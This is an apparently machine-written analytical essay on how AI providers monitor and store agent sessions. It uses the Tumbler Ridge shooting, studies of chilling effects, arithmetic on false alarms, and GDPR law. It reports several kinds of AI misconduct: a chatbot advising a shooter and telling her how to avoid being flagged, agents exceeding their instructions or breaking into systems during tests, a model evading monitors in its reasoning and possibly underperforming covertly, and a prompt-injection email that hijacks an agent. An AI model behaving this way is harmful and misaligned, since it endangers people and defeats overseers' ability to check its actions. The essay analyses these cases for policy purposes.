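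It is still disputed who inside OpenAI wanted to alert the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm with an interest in the case, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to alert the police. British Columbia's government makes a stronger claim, which no court has tested. It alleges in its lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

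The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar had a second account. OpenAI says it discovered that account only after the police published her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In November the magazine Mother Jones published some of her chats from the months before the attack. ChatGPT had called her 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports. The magazine had reported in September that the chatbot also told her how to avoid being flagged.

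The province and the victims' families complain that OpenAI reported too little. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. The province argues that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings, but that depends on what the police would have done with the information eight months earlier. OpenAI has asked the Californian court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. But it has changed its mind about the referral. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, said the company would report the June 2025 account if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

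The opposite complaint is that companies report too much. In *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Kitson (2026) sets the responsibility to report threats against the duty to protect users' confidentiality. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor, and his phone copied the pictures to Google's servers. As Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times the following year, Google's software flagged them as child abuse and the company reported him. The police obtained his Google data with a warrant and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of emails and photos.

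Both complaints can be right, because a company can miss a murderer and report a worried father under the same policy. With a lower threshold for referral, companies would report more people like Van Rootselaar, but also more people who write crime novels or say terrible things when upset. Outsiders can't measure this tradeoff without knowing how many users the companies refer and how many of those users turn out to be dangerous.

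Tumbler Ridge is also a poor argument for storing everyone's sessions for longer, because OpenAI's software had flagged the account and its staff had read the chats. On the evidence so far, the failures came later, in the decision about whether to alert the police and in the ban that the shooter got around. Stored chats matter more for finding out afterwards what happened, but OpenAI has been reluctant to share them. It refused the province's request for her chat history. In October it went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is badly placed to decide who else should see the chats, because it faces dozens of lawsuits over them.

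### Do people hold back when they think someone is watching?

The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. The 32-month study covered the period before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of US internet surveillance. Views fell by roughly a fifth after the leaks, and the earlier upward trend reversed. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker) found that people in the US and 40 of its trading partners also made fewer Google searches for terms that independent raters thought might get a user into trouble with the US government.

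These studies recorded what people did, which is stronger evidence than asking them whether they would hold back. But neither was a randomised experiment, and public interest in terrorism might have faded for other reasons. Fear of a security agency might also be much stronger than unease about a company's reviewers.

*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) studied a situation closer to that of a chatbot user. In the experiment, 239 adults talked about their health and feelings with a virtual interviewer on a screen. Some were told that a person was controlling it and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. So people may mind a human reader more than a program, although the participants who were told about a human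 believed that person was taking part in the conversation as it happened, whereas a provider's reviewer might read it a week later or never.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 after Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect in June 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its secret questions. Consumers have shown no comparable reluctance, and the big chatbots together have more than a billion users. But their continued use is weak evidence about whether they censor themselves, since people could keep using a chatbot while avoiding certain subjects.

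There seems to be no published experiment on whether monitoring changes what people let an agent do. Any change would probably look different from self-censorship in a chat. Marta can leave the word "cancer" out of a message, but she can't easily stop an agent from finding it in her inbox. If she is worried, she may refuse to connect her email or stop using the agent. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to see different monitoring notices and recording which accounts they connect.

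### Why agents raise the stakes

Most of the harm described so far involved chatbots, photo storage or cameras. Public evidence of harm from stored agent sessions is thin, partly because consumer agents are new and partly because most victims of a leak would never learn its source. There are still good reasons to expect the same accidents to do more harm when they involve agent sessions.

The clearest difference between stored agent sessions and stored chats is that sessions can include credentials. A stolen sign-in cookie may let a stranger act as the user, not just read what they said. If an attacker copied the cookies from the cloud browser that Marta's agent used, they might be able to open her clinic's portal, read her results and cancel her appointment. Websites can limit the damage by ending sessions quickly or asking for the password again before important actions. Deleting the chat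 wouldn't help, since the browser keeps its cookies separately.

Agents also collect information that their users have forgotten. An agent searching ten years of email for a receipt may find an old salary dispute or a friend's suicide note. If the provider stores the session, it keeps a second copy of those messages, which can outlast the original. The provider's staff, a security failure or a lawsuit could then expose them. A second copy is less serious than the first, which the mail company already holds.

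Stored sessions can also expose people who email the user. Marta's sister, who wrote to her about a clinic, didn't choose the agent and has no setting that would keep her message out of it. Avoiding AI products herself wouldn't help, because her words arrive through Marta's account. To censor herself effectively, she would have to stop writing frankly to anyone who might use an agent.

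## What monitoring detects and how much it needs to see

When a provider copies a message from Marta's sister, the sister loses some privacy and gets nothing obvious in return. The provider's defence is that it monitors agents to prevent harm. The strength of that defence depends on what the monitoring catches. The defence justifies keeping the message only if the provider couldn't catch the same things without the message.

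Providers watch for three kinds of problems. A user may misuse an agent, for example to defraud people. An outsider may hijack someone else's agent by planting text for it to read. Or an agent may exceed its instructions without any bad actor involved. In its plans for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind its dots, OpenAI similarly distinguishes malicious users from the model's own unauthorised actions. The distinction matters for privacy because some of these problems are visible in a single request, while others only show up over weeks.

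### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

To catch misuse, a provider may need to see anything from one request to many people's sessions. A single request can reveal fraud, such as one telling an agent to email pensioners while posing as their bank. Many requests are more ambiguous. Someone who asks when a neighbour leaves for work might be planning a burglary or a surprise party, and the rest of the conversation may show which. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, describes tests on violence and self-harm in which the wider conversation can reveal a danger that a single message typically does not. It also warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole across several sessions, accounts and products.

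Detecting hijacking usually requires less data. Suppose an email in Marta's inbox contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to forward her test results to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. The instruction arrives in one tool result, so the provider might spot it by checking that result alone. To find out whether the agent obeyed, the provider also has to check Marta's request and the agent's next few steps, which are all in the same session. Comparing sessions could also help the provider find other people who received the same email, which would be useful to those people but isn't necessary to protect Marta.

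Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions but still sometimes follow them. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, tried 1,810 known attacks on Astra. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model.

To detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, a monitor has to compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. OpenAI tested Astra in mock workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even with a policy on when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of cases overall, and the rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate was 8.0%. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a dot goes wrong on an ordinary errand.

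OpenAI also runs a monitor that inspects Astra's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. The company applies it to all outside use of the model that involves tools, which should include dots. Such a monitor needs access to a great deal of data, but it could discard the data after checking it.

Always-on agents complicate this a little because their tasks can last for weeks. If Marta tells a dot on Monday to stop contacting the clinic and it writes to the clinic on Thursday, the monitor needs a record of her instruction to detect the violation. That record doesn't have to include the clinic's letters.

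The three targets also differ in who can check an alert. When an agent has been hijacked or has overreached, the user is usually the victim and knows what the instruction was, so the product can pause and show a prompt such as "Did you want me to send this?" No employee has to open the session. When the user is suspected of misuse, asking them would be pointless. Misuse is therefore the strongest reason for long retention and human reviewers, though most users never commit it.

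### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days

When Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models in June 2026, it argued that some attacks only become visible across multiple requests. Its examples included a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and espionage and data extortion, where each request may look like routine technical work. Anthropic said its software had to analyse prompts and outputs together to detect such campaigns, so the company had to store them temporarily.

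Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September after many firms had objected to the rule, adds a second reason. Criminals sometimes steal a customer's credentials and use the model at that customer's expense. Their requests come from a legitimate account, so the provider may only notice the theft through a change in the account's behaviour, which it can't detect without some record of normal use.

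In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may only show up across multiple interactions, such as an agent carrying on after being told to stop. It also concedes that its existing checks for zero-retention customers run on each interaction separately. This is a good reason to monitor a whole task, but a weaker reason to store a record of it for a month after it finishes.

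Some independent evidence suggests that comparing accounts helps. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A monitor that compared accounts caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, while one that judged each conversation alone still caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

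Providers can also sometimes compare requests without reading everything in them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes software that looks for customers trying to copy a model by asking it large numbers of questions. The detector uses only the questions, not the answers. In an agent session, leaving out the answers would protect Marta's privacy less than it might seem, because the model's input contains her emails. According to the paper, monitoring of this kind raises privacy concerns unless it is combined with data minimisation, access controls and limits on retention.

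None of this explains why the period should be 30 days. Anthropic's help page doesn't explain how the company arrived at the number, though it refers readers to a technical white paper for the relevant threats. According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in August that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days", which could mean a week rather than 30 days.

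### Five requests in fifty days

This example shows how a retention window affects what monitoring can detect. Suppose someone makes five requests, on days 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50. Each looks innocent alone, but together they reveal a plan to defraud an elderly relative. The table assumes that the provider deletes each request at the end of the last day it is allowed to keep it.

| On day | Zero retention holds | A 30-day window holds | A 60-day window holds |
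|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| 10 | Day 10 | Days 0, 10 | Days 0, 10 |
| 20 | Day 20 | Days 0, 10, 20 | Days 0, 10, 20 |
| 40 | Day 40 | Days 10, 20, 40 | Days 0, 10, 20, 40 |
| 50 | Day 50 | Days 20, 40, 50 | All five |

With zero retention, the provider sees only one request at a time. With a 30-day window, it sees at most three of the plan's requests together. If three are enough to raise suspicion, the provider can detect the plan as early as day 20. If recognizing the plan takes four, the provider misses it despite storing a month of everyone's requests. A 60-day window would catch it, but the provider would have to keep everyone's requests for twice as long.

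The right window therefore depends on how quickly the provider expects the pattern to unfold. Hundreds of variations on one prompt might arrive in an afternoon, so a window of a day or two would capture them all. A patient fraudster could work slowly enough to outlast any window that most people would tolerate. Thirty days is a compromise between these cases, and a provider that wants to defend it should publish how many of its detections relied on material more than a week old. Neither company includes this figure in its public case for looking across requests. The figure would also be useful evidence on whether the GDPR's necessity test is met.

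A provider could keep a short note about the day 0 request instead of its text. Anthropic already does something like this with the safety scores it can store for seven years. But a score only helps if the request looked at least slightly suspicious at the time, and the campaigns that are hardest to detect consist of requests that looked harmless.

For consumers, the 30 days are closer to a minimum, because Anthropic keeps their Claude chats until they delete them. All five requests would normally still be on Anthropic's servers on day 50, along with 50 days of other people's requests.

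### What the developers say they have caught

Monitoring's best-documented success is Anthropic's detection of a spying campaign in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the group had divided its attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, but the sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Investigators then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims where appropriate.

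The evidence included the volume of traffic as well as the content of the requests. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than people can work. The model also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files. A provider could store counts like these without storing the text. But Anthropic couldn't have worked out what the group was doing from counts alone, because a busy software company can also send thousands of requests.

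Detection came late for some victims. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The company doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate the delay or tell how much stored history the investigators needed. Anthropic later said it was developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic noticed it.

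Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many more operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a network of fake dating apps and systems built to monitor dissidents. One attacker used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks, during which he compromised a French retail chain, and a political hacking campaign ran for a month on stolen keys. These campaigns would mostly fit inside a 30-day window, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

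The cases suggest that cross-session monitoring can work, but they don't test the 30-day rule. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the Fable or Mythos models to which the rule applies. Anthropic caught the others under its older terms, so the cases can't show how much the company gained by removing zero retention from the firms that had it.

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Like the other reports, this analysis doesn't count the cases that monitoring missed, so the share of malicious accounts that Anthropic caught is unknown. If it overlooked another 100 such accounts, it caught 89% of them, and if it overlooked 8,000, it caught about 9%. All of these reports come from the company that does the monitoring, which chose the cases and describes them as its most notable rather than as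 typical.

Harmful use that monitoring misses usually becomes public only when something terrible happens. OpenAI learned of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account after the police had published her name. A provider could estimate how much its monitors miss by planting staged harmful sessions in its traffic, and it could publish the share they catch. An outside auditor could write the sessions so that the provider's own staff couldn't make the test too easy.

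The most alarming incidents of 2026 are weak evidence for monitoring households. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All of this happened during the companies' own tests of their models, some of which were about cyberattacks, and none of it involved a consumer task such as moving a clinic appointment. The incidents do show that capable agents can go far beyond what their developers intended, and consumer products may run on the same or similar models, so it would be reckless to ignore them. They support close monitoring of laboratory tests, which involve little personal data, but they are much weaker evidence about how long to keep a household's emails.

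### Ten million sessions and a hundred bad ones

Even a very accurate monitor will flag mostly innocent people if the harm it looks for is rare. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real provider.

Suppose an agent product handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. An automated check detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would correctly flag 90 sessions and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

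If employees read every alert, they will open the sessions of about 111 innocent people for each harmful session they find. Reading all the alerts would take one person about 42 working weeks at ten minutes a session.

Suppose a second automated check filters the alerts before any person sees them. It keeps 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
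|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 72 | About 100 | 42% |

The second check leaves reviewers with 172 sessions to read, which takes less than a week, and about 9,900 innocent users no longer have a stranger open their session. It also drops 18 harmful sessions that the first check had caught. That is probably acceptable for refund fraud. For a planned shooting, a provider might reasonably accept many more false alarms to miss fewer cases, which is one reason to set thresholds separately for each kind of harm.

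The second check can also reduce retention, but only if the provider releases each session as soon as that check clears it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. If a provider kept every session flagged by the first check for that long, 10,000 innocent sessions would stay in storage for two years because of errors that lasted a fraction of a second.

The arithmetic assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Even if the second check wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary sessions, it may flag a larger share of the 10,000 false alerts, because a similar program has already flagged them. A crime novelist's research or a nurse's questions about overdoses may look dangerous to both checks for the same reason. If the second check kept half of the false alerts instead of 1%, reviewers would have about 5,000 innocent sessions to read, and only 1.4% of the remaining alerts would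 be true.

According to the Astra system card, OpenAI trains the model's refusals for biological risks separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate" the safeguards. This is sensible, but the safeguards can still miss the same cases if they learned from similar examples. The only way to find out whether they do is to test the second safeguard on the first one's mistakes.

The first check in this example may also be unrealistically accurate. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues tested wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations at the setting described above. At that rate, 10 million sessions would produce about 147,000 false alarms. A provider could choose a setting with fewer false alarms, but the monitor would then catch fewer attacks.

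Monitoring produces a smaller share of false alerts when the problem is more common. With 10,000 harmful sessions instead of 100, the same first check would produce 9,000 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so nearly half of the alerts would be right before any second check. Agents that overreach may well be more common than users who plan serious crimes, though no provider has published a rate for consumer sessions. If they are, live checks for overreach would intrude less on people's privacy per problem found than searches for rare criminals, and the user could clear up many of the false alarms with one tap.

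Anthropic argues that human reviewers of alerts are still useful because they confirm real misuse and clear false positives. The example supports this, since most of the flagged users are innocent even after two checks, and banning them all automatically would usually be a mistake. Human review reduces privacy, but without it an innocent user could lose an account with years of email in it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* also recommends human review before enforcement, along with a clear way to appeal.

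### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. An agent about to exceed its instructions may write there that it is doing so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that this evidence has become less reliable. Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and it is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it succeeded.

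These results don't show that Astra hides things from its users. OpenAI stresses that they come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. It also found no sign that the model conceals messages in ordinary-looking text. But good results in other tests are less reassuring if the model can deliberately underperform without being noticed. Transformer reports that OpenAI admits in the system card that it probably couldn't catch Astra covertly underperforming. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety-related tasks it didn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion, though his job puts him in a better position than most people to judge.

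OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of protection behind the model's own good behaviour. Monitoring covers only what the provider can see. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the spying campaign that it could see only the use of Claude, so it couldn't follow what the group did with other tools. Even a provider that watches Marta's agent perfectly won't know whether the clinic moved her appointment or only displayed a page saying it had.

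The finding about Astra also affects what providers should store. The model's reasoning can be among the most private parts of a session record, and if it is becoming poorer evidence of what the model is doing, there is less reason to keep it after the session ends. A provider could rely more on actions, such as the address an email went to or the amount of a payment, which a model can't disguise just by writing less. It could also collect more of everything, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't rule out.

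## When the GDPR allows a provider to monitor agent sessions

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis to store more of its users' agent sessions. The regulation does not ban safety monitoring, and some of its articles encourage it. But the provider must state what purpose each kind of data serves and be able to show that less data would not be enough. No court seems to have decided how long a company may keep a household's agent sessions for safety, so the best guide is older rulings about apartment-block cameras, a forgotten customer database and a tennis association.

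### Who answers for the errand and who for the monitoring

One errand can have several controllers, since more than one party may decide why and how to use the data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an online clothes shop with Facebook's Like button on its site shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

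A similar split applies to Marta's errand. She decides that the agent should move her appointment, so a company could argue that it only carries out her instructions and is therefore a processor, the GDPR's term for someone who handles data on another's behalf. That argument is debatable for the errand, but it fails for the monitoring, because Marta never asked anyone to score her session for fraud or keep the score for seven years. The company chose to do that, so it is the controller for the monitoring.

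If a start-up builds the agent on another company's model, the start-up is usually the controller for the errand and the model company is its processor. But a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. A model company that keeps a month of prompts to see who is abusing its model therefore needs its own legal basis for keeping Marta's clinic letter, though she may never have heard of the company. Neither company can blame the agent for how it behaves. The ICO accepts that developers don't fully control that behaviour, but they do control whether to release the agent and how much risk to tolerate.

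Marta herself probably has few duties under the GDPR, because it exempts "purely personal or household activity", such as saving a relative's phone number. The Court reads this exemption narrowly and has denied it to a Swedish parish worker who described her colleagues on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). The part of Marta's instruction about moving a clinic appointment should qualify, but the message to Daniel may not, because he is a colleague, the budget meeting is work, and the exemption doesn't cover activities connected with someone's job.

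Marta's household exemption doesn't cover the provider. According to Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. So Marta's sister may have a GDPR claim against the company that stored her message, though she has none against Marta for letting an agent read it.

### Contract, consent and legal obligation

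Article 6 lists six legal bases, and a controller needs at least one for each purpose. Two seldom matter here. One covers the official tasks of public bodies, and the other covers people's vital interests, which might justify calling the police about an imminent shooting.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that a provider can rely on its contract with the user only for processing that is objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract. Checking that an agent has kept to its instructions arguably meets this test, because Marta is paying for an agent that does what she says. Screening her for fraud is harder to justify this way, since the agent could move her appointment without it. This basis also covers only parties to the contract, so it doesn't extend to Marta's sister.

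Consent is a poor legal basis for monitoring because people must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and a fraudster would do so. If the company turned away everyone who refused, it would struggle to show that the remaining users had consented freely. Marta also cannot consent on behalf of her sister, her doctor or Daniel.

A provider can rely on a legal obligation only if EU or national law requires the processing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep track of serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to store households' sessions for a set period. Its requirement to keep logs for at least six months applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent that books appointments normally isn't one.

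The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, which allows a company to process data where this is necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate interests, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* for consultation in October 2024. In them, the EDPB warns companies not to choose this basis automatically on the assumption that it is less demanding than the others, and sets out three tests that a company must pass to use it.

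### Whether the interest counts

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Most safety monitoring should easily meet these conditions. Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) notes that the Court has accepted that even a purely commercial interest can count, in a case about the Royal Dutch tennis association, which had sold its members' details to sponsors. The GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. The interests of third parties also count, such as those of a pensioner who would receive a fake bank email if the provider did not monitor sessions.

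In the *Meta* case the Court held that a private company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in gathering data to help the police detect crime, because that is unrelated to its business. Yet recital 50 allows a company to report a possible crime to the authorities. The sensible reading is that a provider may look for misuse of its own agent and report what it finds, but may not search people's mailboxes for evidence of other offences. For example, an agent looking for Marta's clinic letter might well open an email about her brother's undeclared income, but her provider should not scan her mailbox for evidence of it.

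"Safety" is therefore too vague a purpose. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define the purposes of agents so broadly that they cover everything the agent might do, and providers could define the purposes of monitoring just as broadly. "Finding accounts that use agents to defraud people" is specific enough for a regulator to test.

### Whether less would do

Monitoring fails the necessity test if the company could reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's rights. The Court applied this test in *TK* (2019), where the owners of a Bucharest apartment building had installed cameras in the shared areas after burglaries and vandalism. They had first tried an intercom and magnetic entry cards, which hadn't stopped the crime. The Court thought cameras could be necessary, but the owners still had to consider whether it would be enough to film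 only at night or to obscure areas that didn't need watching. It treated this as part of the same question as data minimisation.

A provider has similar choices. The table applies them to the problems that providers look for, assuming that the automated checks work reasonably well.

| What the provider keeps | Hijacked agent or agent exceeding its instructions | Misuse visible in one session | Misuse spread over many sessions |
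|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after a live check | Enough in most cases; a long task also needs the user's instructions | Enough to block it, but leaves no evidence | Mostly misses it |
| Flagged sessions only | Helps with finding other victims | Enough, with evidence for an appeal | Misses campaigns made of innocent-looking requests |
| Every session for a few days | Adds little | Adds little | Catches fast campaigns |
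| Every session for 30 days | Adds little | Adds little | Also catches some slower ones |

Storing everybody's sessions fails the necessity test for hijacking, overreach and single-session misuse, because checking sessions live and storing only the flagged ones would work about as well. The case for blanket storage rests on misuse spread over many sessions. Since an alternative must work "just as effectively", a company doesn't have to switch to a less intrusive method that catches noticeably fewer attacks, and comparing accounts seems to catch more of them. But storage has to be necessary for the whole 30 days, including the last day.

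Article 5 also sets out the principle of storage limitation, which forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet and television company copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault, then forgot about the copy for more than a year, until an ethical hacker accessed it. The Court accepted that fixing the fault could justify making the copy, but not keeping it after the company had finished the tests and corrected the errors.

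Applied to agents, *Digi* means that a provider should delete a session once the check that required it is over. If an automated check clears Marta's errand on Thursday afternoon, the only possible justification for still holding the session on Friday is to compare it with later ones. The ICO similarly tells organisations not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day.

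Flagged sessions also need a time limit. Once a reviewer decides that Marta was only moving her own appointment, the provider no longer has a reason to keep the session. Storing it for two years would then be very hard to defend, and a safety score that still marked her as a suspect for seven years would also breach Article 5's accuracy principle.

### Whether people's interests outweigh the provider's

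The third test weighs the provider's interest against the interests of the people whose data it holds. The EDPB looks at the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. Marta can probably expect an automated fraud check, as she would from her bank, but she is less likely to expect an employee to read her clinic letter because the check made a mistake. Mentioning this in a privacy policy doesn't make it reasonable to expect, and her sister has had no reason to read the policy.

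On the privacy side of this balance, Ireland's Data Protection Commission has described agents' access to email and direct messages as unprecedented in scale. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, also notes that the people who wrote those messages are unlikely to know about this access. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools collected. The regulator told them that this would be a serious intrusion on users and non-users and would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it.

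The statement concerns training, so it doesn't settle the question for monitoring. Training mainly benefits the company and its future customers, whereas monitoring may immediately protect Marta from a hijacked agent. But the emails are the same, and if using them for training is a serious intrusion, storing them for a month and letting staff read some of them is hardly trivial. Monitoring needs a better justification than training.

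Safeguards can help a company pass the balancing test, but the EDPB doesn't count measures that the GDPR already requires. Encryption and access controls therefore count for little. Measures that could count include deleting cleared sessions early, leaving health portals out of the stored record, or running a second automated check before any employee opens a session.

In the UK, a controller can skip the balancing test for "recognised" legitimate interests, which under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 include preventing and detecting crime. It still has to show that the processing is necessary, so the length of storage matters there too.

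### What would justify thirty days

Article 5(2) requires the controller to prove that it complies. A provider that defends a 30-day window should therefore have figures on how many of its detections relied on older sessions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider detected 1,000 harmful campaigns in a year and could have caught 940 of them using only the last seven days of sessions. Storing sessions for the other 23 days would account for the remaining 60 detections. Those 60 would hardly justify keeping a month of everyone's email if they were refund frauds worth a few hundred euros each, but they might if several were attempts to break into hospitals. The provider would also need to explain why the threat comes from household accounts, since evidence about professional hackers with stolen business credentials is of little use for judging people like Marta.

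The provider should also have tested whether it could store less, for example by rerunning its detectors on old cases with the emails and page text removed, leaving only users' instructions, the tools the agent called and the automated scores. If the detectors still caught nearly all of the campaigns, the provider could no longer claim it needed the clinic letters. Finally, it would have to show that it deletes the sessions on day 31 and hasn't used them for anything else.

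Regulators ask for this sort of evidence. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead supervisor for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) explains that the DPC expects detailed assessments with documented design decisions, and that it may ask a company to pause a launch if the company gives only general assurances.

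### Marta's health data

A provider that passes all three tests still needs an exception under Article 9 to process the health data in the clinic's letter. The article otherwise prohibits processing such data, and its exceptions do not include a legitimate interest or a contract.

The Court defines health data broadly. In *Lindqvist*, it counted a remark that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it counted online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, even those that don't require a prescription. Marta's letter and test result are clearly health data. The model's note that she may have cancer is almost certainly health data too, whether or not it is true.

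Explicit consent is the most realistic exception for Marta's own data. The ICO doubts that consent will work for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for example because they can still use the service properly without sharing sensitive data. When an agent asks for confirmation before opening a health site, as Google's should, the provider could also ask whether it may keep the page for safety checks. Marta would have a genuine choice if the agent still moved her appointment after she said no.

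The provider can't ask her sister the same question, and her sister's message might mention her own treatment. A provider could try to rely on the exception for substantial public interest, but this needs a basis in EU or national law. The UK has a suitable provision for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, with conditions attached. In the EU, whether there is a suitable provision would depend on the member state, and a general wish to make agents safer wouldn't be enough.

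Providers can reply that they aren't looking for health data, and that no one can search a mailbox without finding some. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court accepted that a search engine can't check every web page for sensitive data in advance, and applied the prohibition to it only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A provider could ask for the same treatment. But the Court held in the *Meta* case that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole collection. The search engine was also indexing pages that others had already published, whereas the provider is copying private messages. A brief automated scan has a fair chance of withstanding these objections. Bulk storage of mailboxes and clinic pages looks much harder to defend, and is probably the most vulnerable part of the 30-day case.

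### Daniel and the sister, whom nobody told

When a controller gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned, Article 14 requires it to tell that person who it is, what it is doing with the data and why. It must do so within a month, or by its first message to the person if it uses the data to contact them.

Informing Daniel would be easy. The agent is writing to him anyway, so the email could end with a line saying that Marta's AI agent sent it and a link to the provider's privacy notice. The sister is harder to inform because the agent only read her message. The provider would have to work out who she is, find her address and write to her about Marta's use of an agent, which would further invade both sisters' privacy. Article 14 has an exception for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and it probably applies here. But a company that relies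 on it must still protect those people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Deleting the message straight away would minimize the number of people the provider needs to inform.

The ICO calls this kind of data use "invisible processing" and warns that it can prevent people from exercising their rights. Some companies also argue that they need secrecy because criminals could evade a fraud detector if they knew it existed or how it worked. The Irish regulator acknowledges this concern but insists that companies inform people before processing their data, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. A provider can do so safely by telling the public that it scans agent sessions for fraud and keeps them for a week, without revealing which patterns trigger an alert.

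### One session, several purposes

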